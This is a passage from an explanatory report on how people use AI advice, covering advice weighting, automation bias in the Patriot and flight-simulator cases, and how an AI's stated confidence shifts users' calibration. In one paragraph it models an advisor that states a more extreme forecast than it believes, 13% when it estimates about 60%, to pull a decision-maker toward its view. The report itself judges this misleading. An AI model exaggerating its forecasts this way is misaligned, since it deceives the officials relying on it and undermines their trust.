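The evidence that discounting the advice made the professionals less accurate is thinner than the evidence that they discounted it, because it rests on three forecasts and the difference in accuracy was only just statistically significant. The advice was also poor. It gave a 20% chance that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, and Tesla didn't. It gave a 12% chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of that year, which happened two days before the deadline. It gave a 54% chance that Britain would formally start its exit from the European Union by July 2017, which also happened. The average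 Brier score for these three forecasts is 0.34, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. If the advice had been better, the professionals might have lost more accuracy by discounting it.

If other officials behave the same way, AI advice would have little effect on their overconfidence, whether the AI is overconfident or well calibrated. At a weight of 0.15, an AI estimate of 60% would lower an official's estimate from 90% to only about 86%.

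### Stated preferences are a poor guide

MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* describes a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies on whether people prefer advice from an AI or from a person. People preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task didn't call for a personal approach, as in predicting a product's sales. If either condition failed, they preferred a human. Another meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), found that consumers were slightly averse to AI, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, though the result depended heavily on the context and on how researchers studied it.

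These preferences don't show how far people will move toward the advice. Aydin and Malle found in *Dissociated Responses to AI* that advice from an AI persuaded people as strongly as advice from a human. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a language model or another person, or got no advice. They preferred the model's advice, but final donations didn't differ between the three groups.

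That experiment also raises a problem for anyone who tests an AI before deploying it. When the researchers asked the model directly how much of £97 to donate, it gave the full amount in all 20 tries. Its conversations with participants had no such effect on what they gave. The researchers conclude that a model's answers in isolation may not carry over to the advice it gives in conversation. Most of the calibration tests described earlier questioned models directly, so an official who talks a problem through with an AI may get a different impression of the odds than the model's test answers would give.

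### Experiments on consulting language models

In one experiment, people used AI advice much as they used other advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 participants played a city manager who forecast things like the number of applications for a grant program. The advice was labeled as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. Participants gave these sources average weights of 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44, respectively, close to the 0.39 in the meta-analysis.

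Another method, which fits a single weight to everyone's answers at once, gave 0.65 for the city's AI and 0.55 for each of the other two. Cases where the advice was far from the first estimate count for more under this method, so the higher figures suggest that people moved a larger share of the way toward the advice when the disagreement was large. The uncertainty is wide, though (0.42 to 0.79 for the city's AI). The researchers wrote the advice beforehand, so the experiment tested responses to labels and numbers, not conversation with a live model.

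When participants saw recommendations from both AI systems, the second method estimated that they gave a weight of 0.37 to the city's AI and 0.28 to the personal one. The total of 0.65 was the same as for the city's AI alone, which fits the earlier finding that extra opinions add little to the total weight.

Advice has no effect on people who don't look at it. In some rounds, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see what the personal AI recommended. They obtained the advice in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 25% of rounds with a ten-character code. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained it. The longer codes came later, so some participants may have grown tired of the task. If officials consult an AI on a quarter of their decisions and give its advice a weight of 0.4 when they do, the average weight over all their decisions is 0.1.

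Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 people to plan events such as a staff retreat and let them request advice that GPT-4 had written. People who were less confident in themselves and more confident in AI were more likely to ask for it. An institution that makes its AI advisor optional may therefore miss its most overconfident staff. In a second study, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people received advice, and receiving it increased people's confidence in themselves and in the AI.

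Partial movement also gives advisors a reason to exaggerate. In Liu and Sinchaisri's mathematical model, an advisor who knows that the decision-maker will move only part of the way recommends something more extreme than the advisor believes. To bring a person from a first estimate of $p$ to a target of $r$, the advice must be

$$p + \frac{r - p}{w}.$$

An AI would have to give a forecast of 13% to bring the official from 90% to 60% at a weight of 0.39. It would then be telling her that the ceasefire will almost certainly collapse when it actually estimates that the ceasefire will probably hold. She would be badly misled if she took the number at face value, and scoring the AI's forecasts would reveal the exaggeration. An institution that wants officials to move further toward the AI's advice would do better to show them evidence that the AI is accurate.

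### Whether people prefer advisors who sound certain

People may give more weight to an advisor who sounds sure. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisors who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. The students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor and thought that advisor knew more. Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for treating confidence as a sign of knowledge.

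Trusting the more confident advisor makes sense when advisors are well calibrated, because a forecaster who can honestly say 90% knows more than one who can only say 60%. It misleads people when they can't tell whether an advisor's confidence reflects knowledge. If officials choose between AI systems by how confident the systems sound, they would favor the more overconfident one.

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) had a more encouraging result. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people forecast an uncertain event after getting advice, then rated the advice or chose between two advisors. They thought less of advisors who said they were "not sure", but didn't mind those who gave a numerical probability or a range, or who said that one outcome was more likely than another. Given the choice, they more often picked an advisor who gave uncertain advice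 over one who gave certain advice.

In later studies, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) attached a confidence interval, or range of plausible values, to an advisor's numerical estimate. In all but one study, participants were at least somewhat more likely to choose the advisor's estimate over their own when it came with an interval.

The findings differ partly because the studies compared different kinds of advice. Both advisors in Price and Stone's study gave probabilities, and the students preferred the one whose probabilities were more extreme. Gaertig and Simmons compared advice that admitted uncertainty with advice that didn't. People might well prefer "80%" to a flat "yes" and also prefer "95%" to "80%". If so, an AI advisor could give probabilities without putting people off, but they might still prefer an advisor that gave more extreme ones.

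How an AI expresses uncertainty should also matter. On this evidence, people should prefer "there is a 66% chance that the ceasefire will hold" to "I'm not sure, but I think it will hold", although the first expresses just as much uncertainty. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, a business school's summary of the 2018 studies, mentions that people disliked one kind of uncertain advice, in which an advisor who seemed confident added "probably". Language models often write this way, adding a hedge to fluent prose. But all these studies used human or fictional advisors and mostly measured ratings and choices, so they don't establish how much further people move toward an AI that sounds certain.

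### An overconfident assistant that reduced people's errors

An early experiment with language models tested overconfident advice directly. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people in November 2023 to forecast six quantities for the end of the year, such as the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December. Each person could consult one of three chatbots while answering:

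- a version of GPT-4 with instructions to reason like a superforecaster
- the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events have happened before)
- an older, weaker model with instructions not to forecast at all, which served as the control

When the researchers asked the two GPT-4 assistants the six questions directly, the overconfident one was less accurate on all of them. Its forecast for refugees was 471% too high, compared with 20% for the other. Yet both assistants helped. The table gives errors in units of the control group's standard deviation, so the six questions count equally.

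| | Control | Superforecasting assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average error without the bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Compared with the control, the assistants reduced error by 24% and 28%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But one question, about the computing power of the bitcoin network, had an outsized effect. Many people seem to have confused this figure with the price of a bitcoin and so guessed far too low. Users of the overconfident assistant gave much higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without that question, the superforecasting assistant reduced error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. The researchers decided to drop the question only after seeing the results, but the confusion is a good reason to exclude it.

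Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model made people think harder. The overconfident assistant may also have helped by giving a rough figure to people who had no idea where to start. For example, its forecast of the number of AI papers that would appear in December was 322% too high, but its users still had smaller errors on that question than the control group (0.47 compared with 0.68). On the dollar-ruble exchange rate, which people could look up more easily, its forecast was 70% too high and its users did worse than the control group.

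The median forecasts support this explanation. A few wild guesses can greatly increase an average error but barely affect a median. Without the bitcoin question, the error for the medians was 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.28 with the overconfident one. The overconfident assistant seems to have prevented wild guesses while making typical forecasts less accurate. On those five questions, an institution that already takes the median of its analysts' forecasts would have been worse off with the overconfident assistant. On all six questions, however, the medians from the group using that assistant were the most accurate of the three.

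The benefit is hard to interpret because everyone in the experiment, including the control group, used a chatbot. People might have done as well or better alone. The older model might have distracted its users, though the researchers think it unlikely that the assistants did overall harm.

More importantly, the experiment measured error, not confidence. Someone who lowers a forecast of refugee arrivals from 200,000 to 50,000 after consulting an assistant may be closer to the truth but far too sure of the new figure. Participants gave only one forecast for each question, so the experiment also didn't measure how far anyone moved. Sun and colleagues asked people for their confidence before and after they saw a model's answer, and found that accuracy and overconfidence both rose.

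## Automation bias: when people stop checking the machine

Automation bias means using a machine's output in place of checking other evidence. An official can give an AI's forecast a lot of weight and still avoid this bias. For example, she might read the field reports on a ceasefire, learn that the rebels are moving artillery toward the border, and lower her estimate that the ceasefire will hold, whatever the AI predicted.

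Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. For example, an AI's summary leaves out enemy artillery, and the official never opens the report that mentions it. A commission error is following the machine when other available evidence contradicts it. For example, the AI recommends withdrawing troops, and the official gives the order without reading a report that contradicts the recommendation, or despite having read it.

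Automation bias depends on whether a person would notice evidence against the machine's advice, not on how much weight she gives that advice. Suppose the official adopts the AI's forecast completely because she knows its record is much better than hers. If she still reads the reports, and would change her mind on learning about the artillery, she hasn't stopped checking. Another official might move only a third of the way toward the forecast and still show automation bias, if he skips the reports because the AI has already covered the subject. Judge-advisor experiments can't measure this, because their participants usually have nothing to check the advice against.

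### The flight-simulator experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the founding experiments in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes one with 80 students. The students used a joystick to track a moving target, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half also had an automated aid that displayed a message when they needed to respond. The researchers warned these students that the aid sometimes failed but that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid missed six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

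| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the six the aid didn't flag | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses on the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved overall performance because it was usually right. But the students gave about 13 more correct responses per 100 events when it worked and about 52 fewer per 100 when it failed. If they had relied just as heavily on an aid that failed on more than about a fifth of the events, it would have done more harm than good.

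On average, the students underrated the aid. They thought it was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

They might have seen the gauges and discounted them, or they might not have looked. To find out, Skitka asked 70 other students to imagine flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. Each student made 18 choices, across which the stated reliabilities of the computer and the gauges varied. On average they showed no preference for the computer, and they mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concludes that people make commission errors because they fail to look. The evidence is indirect, since the written scenario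 gave everyone the gauge readings, but it suggests that people can weigh contrary evidence sensibly once they see it.

In another experiment, 48 pairs of students who shared the monitoring made about as many errors as 48 students who worked alone. Displaying "Verify" with each instruction made no difference either. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed as many unflagged events as before.

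Professional pilots are also susceptible. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots described their decisions afterward, they tended to "remember" expected cues that hadn't appeared. A pilot who falsely remembers a confirming gauge reading could easily become overconfident, and would honestly report having checked.

### Attention and workload

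In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on automation in aviation, medicine and the military. According to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they distinguished complacency (relying on automated advice) from bias (adopting it without independent checking). They explained both by how people divide limited attention. Checking a machine takes attention from other work, so people are especially likely to skip it when they are busy.

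On this account, a busy person has reason to stop checking an aid that is nearly always right and attend to other tasks, because checking rarely finds an error. Automation bias therefore needn't come from laziness or excessive faith in machines. But if the students with the aid had simply moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have tracked the target better than the students without it, and they didn't.

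The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions from an AI when correcting them took extra work, or when they had a more favorable view of AI.

If reliability makes checking seem pointless, people should miss a larger share of a machine's errors as it gets better. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found this pattern, with people making more automation-bias errors when an aid was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. A better machine can still be worth having. Suppose an AI advisor is wrong on 20% of questions and its users catch half of the errors, so errors get through on 10% of questions. If a new version is wrong on only 5% and users stop checking it, errors get through on 5%.

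Time pressure may make the errors larger rather than more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples with AI support. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold, correcting a mistake 29 times and abandoning a right answer 38 times. Switches away from a right answer made up about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth under pressure.

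### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people use an AI's advice in a military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. The picture hid some features partly or completely. In most rounds, participants then saw a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

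People with some background in AI were the most likely to switch after seeing an AI recommendation. The table gives Horowitz and Kahn's estimates of the chance of switching as each measure rises from its lowest to its highest level.

| Measure | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (having heard or read about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (answers to two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
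| Experience (programming and using AI tools) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, those who know a little think they understand it but don't know where it fails, and those with more experience know when to question it. If they are right, an hour's introduction to AI could leave officials more prone to automation bias than no training would.

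But switching isn't the same as automation bias. Many participants had good reason to take advice, because the recommendation was often right and they had identified only 53% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds, hardly better than guessing. The estimates for the highest levels also rest on few people, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, looked more directly at errors. In May 2025, they gave the task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They considered only rounds in which the picture showed enough for people to check the AI. When its advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for differences between the groups. The cadets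 also switched nearly twice as often when the advisor had been extensively tested as when it was still being tested, while the matched public switched at nearly the same rate for both.

This is encouraging for military users, but it doesn't establish that training reduced their errors. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77% right in practice against 52% for the public, and the two surveys were three years apart. Background in AI didn't predict errors once the researchers accounted for the difference between the groups. But they tested only whether errors rose or fell steadily with AI background, so they could have missed a peak among people with a moderate amount. The experiment also didn't measure omission errors, because participants never had to notice something the AI had failed to flag.

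### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Patriot is an air-defense system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them as friendly or hostile, and guides missiles to targets. It can fire automatically unless someone stops it, or select targets and wait for a person to order the launch. Breaking Defense reports that two of Patriot's 11 launches in the war hit allied aircraft.

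*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, analyzes the shootings. It draws on a 2005 review in which the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, blamed a series of human and machine failures.

The machine wrongly classified allied aircraft as threats. Its tracking failed, as did the equipment meant to distinguish friendly planes from enemy missiles.

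The crews made commission errors. In some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, so it couldn't fire unless a person approved, and someone approved firing on a misidentified aircraft.

The Army had made that approval likely. Its 2002 guidance made the automatic mode the default, because crews have very little time to react to a ballistic missile. Training was largely rote drills, with little practice in judgment. Crews had also come to trust Patriot after its success in the 1991 Gulf War. The review also found Patriot's displays and software poorly suited to the mission. *Machine Failing* (2024), which includes the 2003 shootings among its cases, blames such accidents more on poor contact between soldiers and software contractors during development.

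The Army had prepared its crews to face many missiles, but most of what they saw was friendly. Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications* cites the review's figures for the first 30 days of fighting, which were nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft flights. If Patriot had correctly identified all nine attacks and misclassified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms, nearly a third of all its alarms. Even with that low error rate, a crew that treated every alarm as certain would have been overconfident by about 30 percentage points.

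It's less clear that the crews had a real chance to notice contrary evidence. Brookings judges that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the Tornado shooting, though other systems might have prevented it had they worked. If a crew has seconds to decide and no independent way to identify the aircraft, the organization has made it impossible to check the machine, so the crew's failure to check isn't neglect. The F-18 shooting came after the Army had introduced measures meant to put humans firmly in control. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Requiring a person to approve the machine's decision is therefore a safeguard only if that person has the time, information and training to reject it.

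### Whether this applies to AI that gives reasons

Patriot crews received a classification and had very little time to check it. An official asking an AI about a ceasefire may have days, and she can ask for reasons. Those reasons could help her find a mistake, but she could also find them so convincing that she doesn't look for one.

Whether an AI's explanations increase or reduce over-reliance seems to depend on how hard they are to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which explanations sometimes made people rely on AI too much, but reduced over-reliance when checking the output was easy compared with doing the task alone. If the AI cites a monitor's report that there were no violations last week, an official can open the report. If it argues that both sides are exhausted, she would almost have to redo the analysis to check it. She also has no source that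 is always right about the future, so she could check a forecast diligently and still miss the error.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, considers it plausible that fluent, assured language worsens automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. Its clearest evidence of automation bias comes from an experiment that involved no conversation. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

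| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop overstates how much the wrong suggestions reduced accuracy compared with working alone, because the correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the middle column. Still, the radiologists could see the mammogram each time, and when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced ones were wrong more than half the time.

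There is some evidence that language models also cause automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomized trial in which wrong output from a leading model biased physicians' diagnoses. The trial doesn't show that the model's fluent prose caused the bias. To test that, researchers would have to give some physicians the same wrong diagnosis without the explanation.

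Results from ordinary medical work are more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some physicians received help from a chatbot during real consultations. The researchers tried to tell from the physicians' notes which consultations had involved the chatbot, and did little better than chance. They see this as evidence that the physicians didn't simply adopt its assessments. But if the chatbot mostly reached the same conclusions physicians would have reached anyway, copying would be hard to detect from the notes. The researchers also didn't plant errors to see whether the physicians would catch them.

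These studies make it likely that automation bias extends to conversational AI, but they don't show whether it is stronger or weaker there than with alarms and classifiers. An official who consults an AI about one major decision probably has more attention to spare than someone monitoring gauges. But an analyst who has to summarize forty reports before noon has little to spare, much like the students with the joystick.

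### When people ignore the machine or follow it selectively

People also reject correct machine advice. In 1988, the US Navy ship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Its AEGIS defense system had correctly identified the plane as a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita point out that the Navy had trained its crews to rely on their own judgment more than the Army did with its Patriot crews.

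Physicians can also fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with a language model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

The West Point study offers less support for this than it appears to. It reports that both cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but the number of trials suggests that this figure includes people who were right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed. The figure therefore can't show how often people rejected advice they needed.

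Public officials may rarely defer outright to algorithmic tools. For *From Satisficing to Artificing*, Snow asked officials who deal directly with the public how they used these tools. Most combined the tool's output with their own judgment, some ignored it and few deferred to it. But interviews can miss automation bias because people don't always know they have stopped checking, as the pilots' false memories suggest.

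Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people defer to algorithms and whether they follow their advice selectively. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In a second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. A third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal over a discriminatory government algorithm, which may have made the civil servants more careful.

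These experiments measured people's decisions but not their confidence, so they are only indirect evidence about overconfidence. Skipping a check doesn't make someone overconfident if she lowers her confidence to match. For example, an official who knows she hasn't read the field reports could put the ceasefire's chances at 70% instead of 90%. The risk of overconfidence is greater when she reads the AI's reasons and feels that she has checked.

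Selective adherence could make people overconfident even if the AI is well calibrated. Suppose an official starts out 90% sure on every question, and the AI puts her favored outcome at 97% on half of them and 60% on the other half. If she moves 30% of the way toward every forecast, her average confidence falls to about 87%. If she does this only when the forecast is above 90%, her average confidence rises to 91%.

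## Whether people take on the AI's level of confidence

An AI advisor could make an official more confident even about questions she never asked it. Suppose she consults it on dozens of small matters each week, and it answers nearly all of them with 95% confidence. She then makes a judgment about a ceasefire on her own. If the AI's answers have changed how sure she feels in general, she may say she is 92% confident when she would otherwise have said 85%. Psychologists call this confidence alignment, which means that a person's confidence in their own judgment shifts toward the confidence that someone else, or an AI, states.

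Taking on an AI's level of confidence differs from taking its advice. An official who raises her forecast of a ceasefire from 90% to 92% because an AI forecasts 97% may be responding to information the AI has about that ceasefire. If she only becomes more confident in the answers she gives without the AI, she has learned nothing about ceasefires, and the extra confidence makes any overconfidence worse.

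People take on one another's level of confidence. *The Social Transmission of Overconfidence* (Cheng, Anderson and Tenney, 2021) reports six studies in which people who saw an overconfident peer began to overrate their own rank relative to others, a bias called overplacement. The effect lasted for days, carried over to other tasks and spread to third parties. But people picked it up only from members of their own group, and officials may not see an AI as a member of theirs. The studies also measured overplacement, which matters less for an official's decision than being too sure of a forecast.

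Cheng and colleagues criticize a 1993 study in which people took a test, saw an overconfident peer's answers and took the same test again. The participants became more overconfident, but they had also copied many of the peer's answers, so they may just have trusted those answers. A better study would measure people's confidence in answers they give before seeing any advice.

### Predicting incomes alongside an AI

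Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, tested whether people take on an AI's level of confidence, using 270 American adults. Participants read eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and years of education, and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered 40 questions alone, then 40 alongside an AI, then another 40 alone. On the questions with the AI, they gave their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's. The AI was a simple statistical model that was right 80% of the time, and its confidence averaged 80.4%. The participants were right 64% of the time.

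The gap between each person's average confidence and the AI's shrank by about 0.4 standard deviations when the AI was introduced, and was still 0.3 below its starting level after the AI was removed. Participants' accuracy didn't change. In some groups the AI advised and the person decided, in others the more confident of the two decided, and in the rest the person only watched the AI decide. These roles made no significant difference, so an official who only reads an AI's forecasts might also be affected.

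Whether alignment helped or harmed someone's calibration depended on where they stood. The table shows participants' positions during the middle stage.

| Participant's confidence | People | Effect of moving toward the AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Above their accuracy, below the AI's confidence | 201 | Calibration gets worse |
| Above their accuracy, above the AI's confidence | 25 | Calibration improves |
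| Below their accuracy, below the AI's confidence | 44 | Calibration improves, then worsens if they go too far |

Alignment may also make confidence less informative. In the first stage, the more accurate participants tended to be slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17). In the later stages, this correlation fell to 0.06 and 0.03. If all of an agency's analysts drift toward the same level of confidence, a minister can no longer use confidence to tell which of them to believe.

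Among participants who had the AI as an advisor, those with worse calibration also rejected more of its correct advice. Li and colleagues think this is because these participants had become too sure of their own answers. An AI could therefore make people less willing to take its advice by raising their confidence.

The experiment had no group that answered all 120 questions without the AI, so practice alone might have made people more confident. The AI's average confidence was also the same for everyone, and most people started below it, so a general rise in confidence would have moved them closer to the AI's level. Some who started above it became less confident, which the researchers take as evidence against a general rise. But people who give unusually high ratings once tend to give more ordinary ones the next time, with or without an AI. To separate these explanations, researchers would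 have to randomly assign people to AIs that express different levels of confidence.

### A cautious and a certain version of the same AI

The blood cell experiment, *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, used random assignment of this kind. Its 300 novices estimated the probability that each cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. After studying 40 labeled examples, they judged 100 cells and saw the right answer after each. They then judged another 100 and saw the AI's prediction after each. Finally, they judged 180 cells with no AI and no answers, and a better Brier score raised their chance of a bonus.

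Three groups of 100 people saw the same AI's predictions, one as the original probabilities, one as recalibrated probabilities, and one as verdicts without probabilities. All three groups knew the AI was about 94% accurate. The original probabilities were too cautious because the researchers had trained the AI to reproduce human probability judgments. More than 80% of the recalibrated probabilities were at most 10% or at least 90%.

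| What the novices saw | AI's calibration error | Novices' error at first | Novices' error in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, cautious probabilities | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.041 |
| Recalibrated, very certain probabilities | 0.005 | 0.062 | About the same |
| Verdicts only | – | 0.067 | About the same |

Only the cautious display improved people's calibration, cutting the typical gap from about 25 points to 20. The researchers also fitted the log-odds formula used for recalibration. Among novices who saw the cautious display, the fitted value of $a$ rose from 0.29 to 0.55, where 1 means no correction for being too extreme. With $b$ set to 0, the formula corrects a novice's 90% to about 65% at first and 77% in the final test.

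The novices had become more cautious in general without learning which cells warranted caution. All three groups started at about 70% accuracy and improved by 3 or 4 points, with no clear difference between them. The researchers recalibrated everyone's judgments, which cancels any uniform change in certainty, and checked whether the judgments had become more informative. They had become only slightly more informative, and no more so among novices who saw probabilities than among those who saw verdicts. The cautious display therefore worked much like the two-minute text in Friedman's survey, and it would presumably harm someone who was already underconfident.

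### Why an honest AI can fail to teach caution

An AI's confidence reflects its own accuracy, not its user's. A well-calibrated AI that is right 94% of the time will be about 94% confident on average. If a novice who is right 70% of the time copies that level of confidence without becoming more accurate, she will be overconfident by 24 points, enough to make her Brier score worse than if she answered 50% every time.

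The more accurate an AI is, the less people can learn from it about how to express uncertainty. A perfect AI would be justified in giving 0% or 100% every time, which is the same as giving the right answers. The novices had already seen the right answers for their first 100 cells, but those who later saw only verdicts were as badly calibrated in the final test as at the start.

But the very certain display didn't make novices more confident either. Nearly half of their early judgments were at most 10% or at least 90%, compared with over 80% of the AI's, so they had room to become more extreme. Their share of these extreme judgments hardly changed, while the share fell below 40% in the group randomly assigned to the cautious display.

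Incentives may explain why this result differs from the income experiment. The novices' bonus depended on their Brier scores, and the instructions warned them that being certain and wrong would cost them. In the income experiment, the bonus depended only on accuracy, so participants lost no money by overstating their confidence. The novices also knew the AI was 94% accurate, so they could attribute its certainty to skill that they lacked. This evidence better supports the claim that a cautious AI can reduce unwarranted certainty than the claim that a confident one spreads it.

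It is also unclear how long alignment lasts. Both experiments tested people within a single session, on the same kind of question. Colombatto and colleagues checked for carryover to a new task in their second study. Everyone planned four events, the first and fourth without help, and a random half received AI advice on the second and third. The advice had no effect on how confident people felt about planning the fourth.

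Even the increase in self-confidence they report for the events with advice is less clear than it sounds. People's average confidence in themselves afterward was about the same with and without advice. The advice only weakened the link between their confidence before and after the task. The AI in this study gave a written plan with no stated confidence, so participants had no number to align their own confidence with.

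### Learning to discount what the AI says

People may be able to learn that an AI overstates its confidence and adjust for it. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 people over 50 rounds. In each round, participants watched colored dots for a second, saw which color the AI said was more common and how confident it was, and judged whether the AI was right. They immediately learned whether their judgment was correct. The two colors were always equally common, so people could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

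The AI was right half the time in every version. In the reversed version, it was more confident when it was wrong.

| The AI's confidence | Judged correctly, rounds 1–10 | Judged correctly, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with an overconfident or underconfident AI as with the standard one. Reversed confidence was much harder, and 44% of those who faced it never learned to deal with it, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

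Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which people mentally apply the log-odds formula for recalibration, where $b$ is a person's general trust in the AI and $a$ is how strongly they respond to its confidence. After each round, people adjust both in proportion to the error in their estimate of the AI's chance of being right. With the overconfident AI, $b$ fell on average from 0.62 to −1.9, while $a$ rose from roughly 0.5 to nearly 3. By these figures, people at first took a stated 60% to mean that the AI had about a 70% chance of being right, but after 50 rounds they took it to mean about 32%.

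This is good evidence against the idea that people are bound to believe an overconfident AI. But the task made learning unusually easy. The AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones so cleanly that a perfect learner could have judged 97% of them correctly. Participants also had no opinions of their own to defend. And the experiment measured only people's trust in the AI, so someone could learn to discount the AI's confidence and still be overconfident about their own forecasts.

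*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which 252 people identified American cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. In the first experiment, participants practiced on ten photographs without learning the answers, and only 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed its overconfidence. In the second, the researchers told participants that the AI was overconfident and gave them the answers to the practice questions, and 74% recognized the overconfidence.

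The warning didn't improve their results. They accepted less of the AI's wrong advice but also rejected more of its right advice. The overconfident AI raised their accuracy by about 7 points without the warning and 8 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The well-calibrated AI raised accuracy by about 12 points in both experiments. People who learned that the AI's confidence was too high also lost trust in its answers, although the answers were as accurate as before. An institution that knows its AI is overconfident would probably do better to correct the AI's confidence numbers before anyone sees them than to attach a warning.

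Participants could hardly have learned to make the correction themselves from ten practice questions. An AI that is right 80% of the time gets only about one more of them right than an AI that is right 70% of the time. A person would need to see around 140 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in accuracy at the usual 5% threshold.

### What happens without prompt feedback

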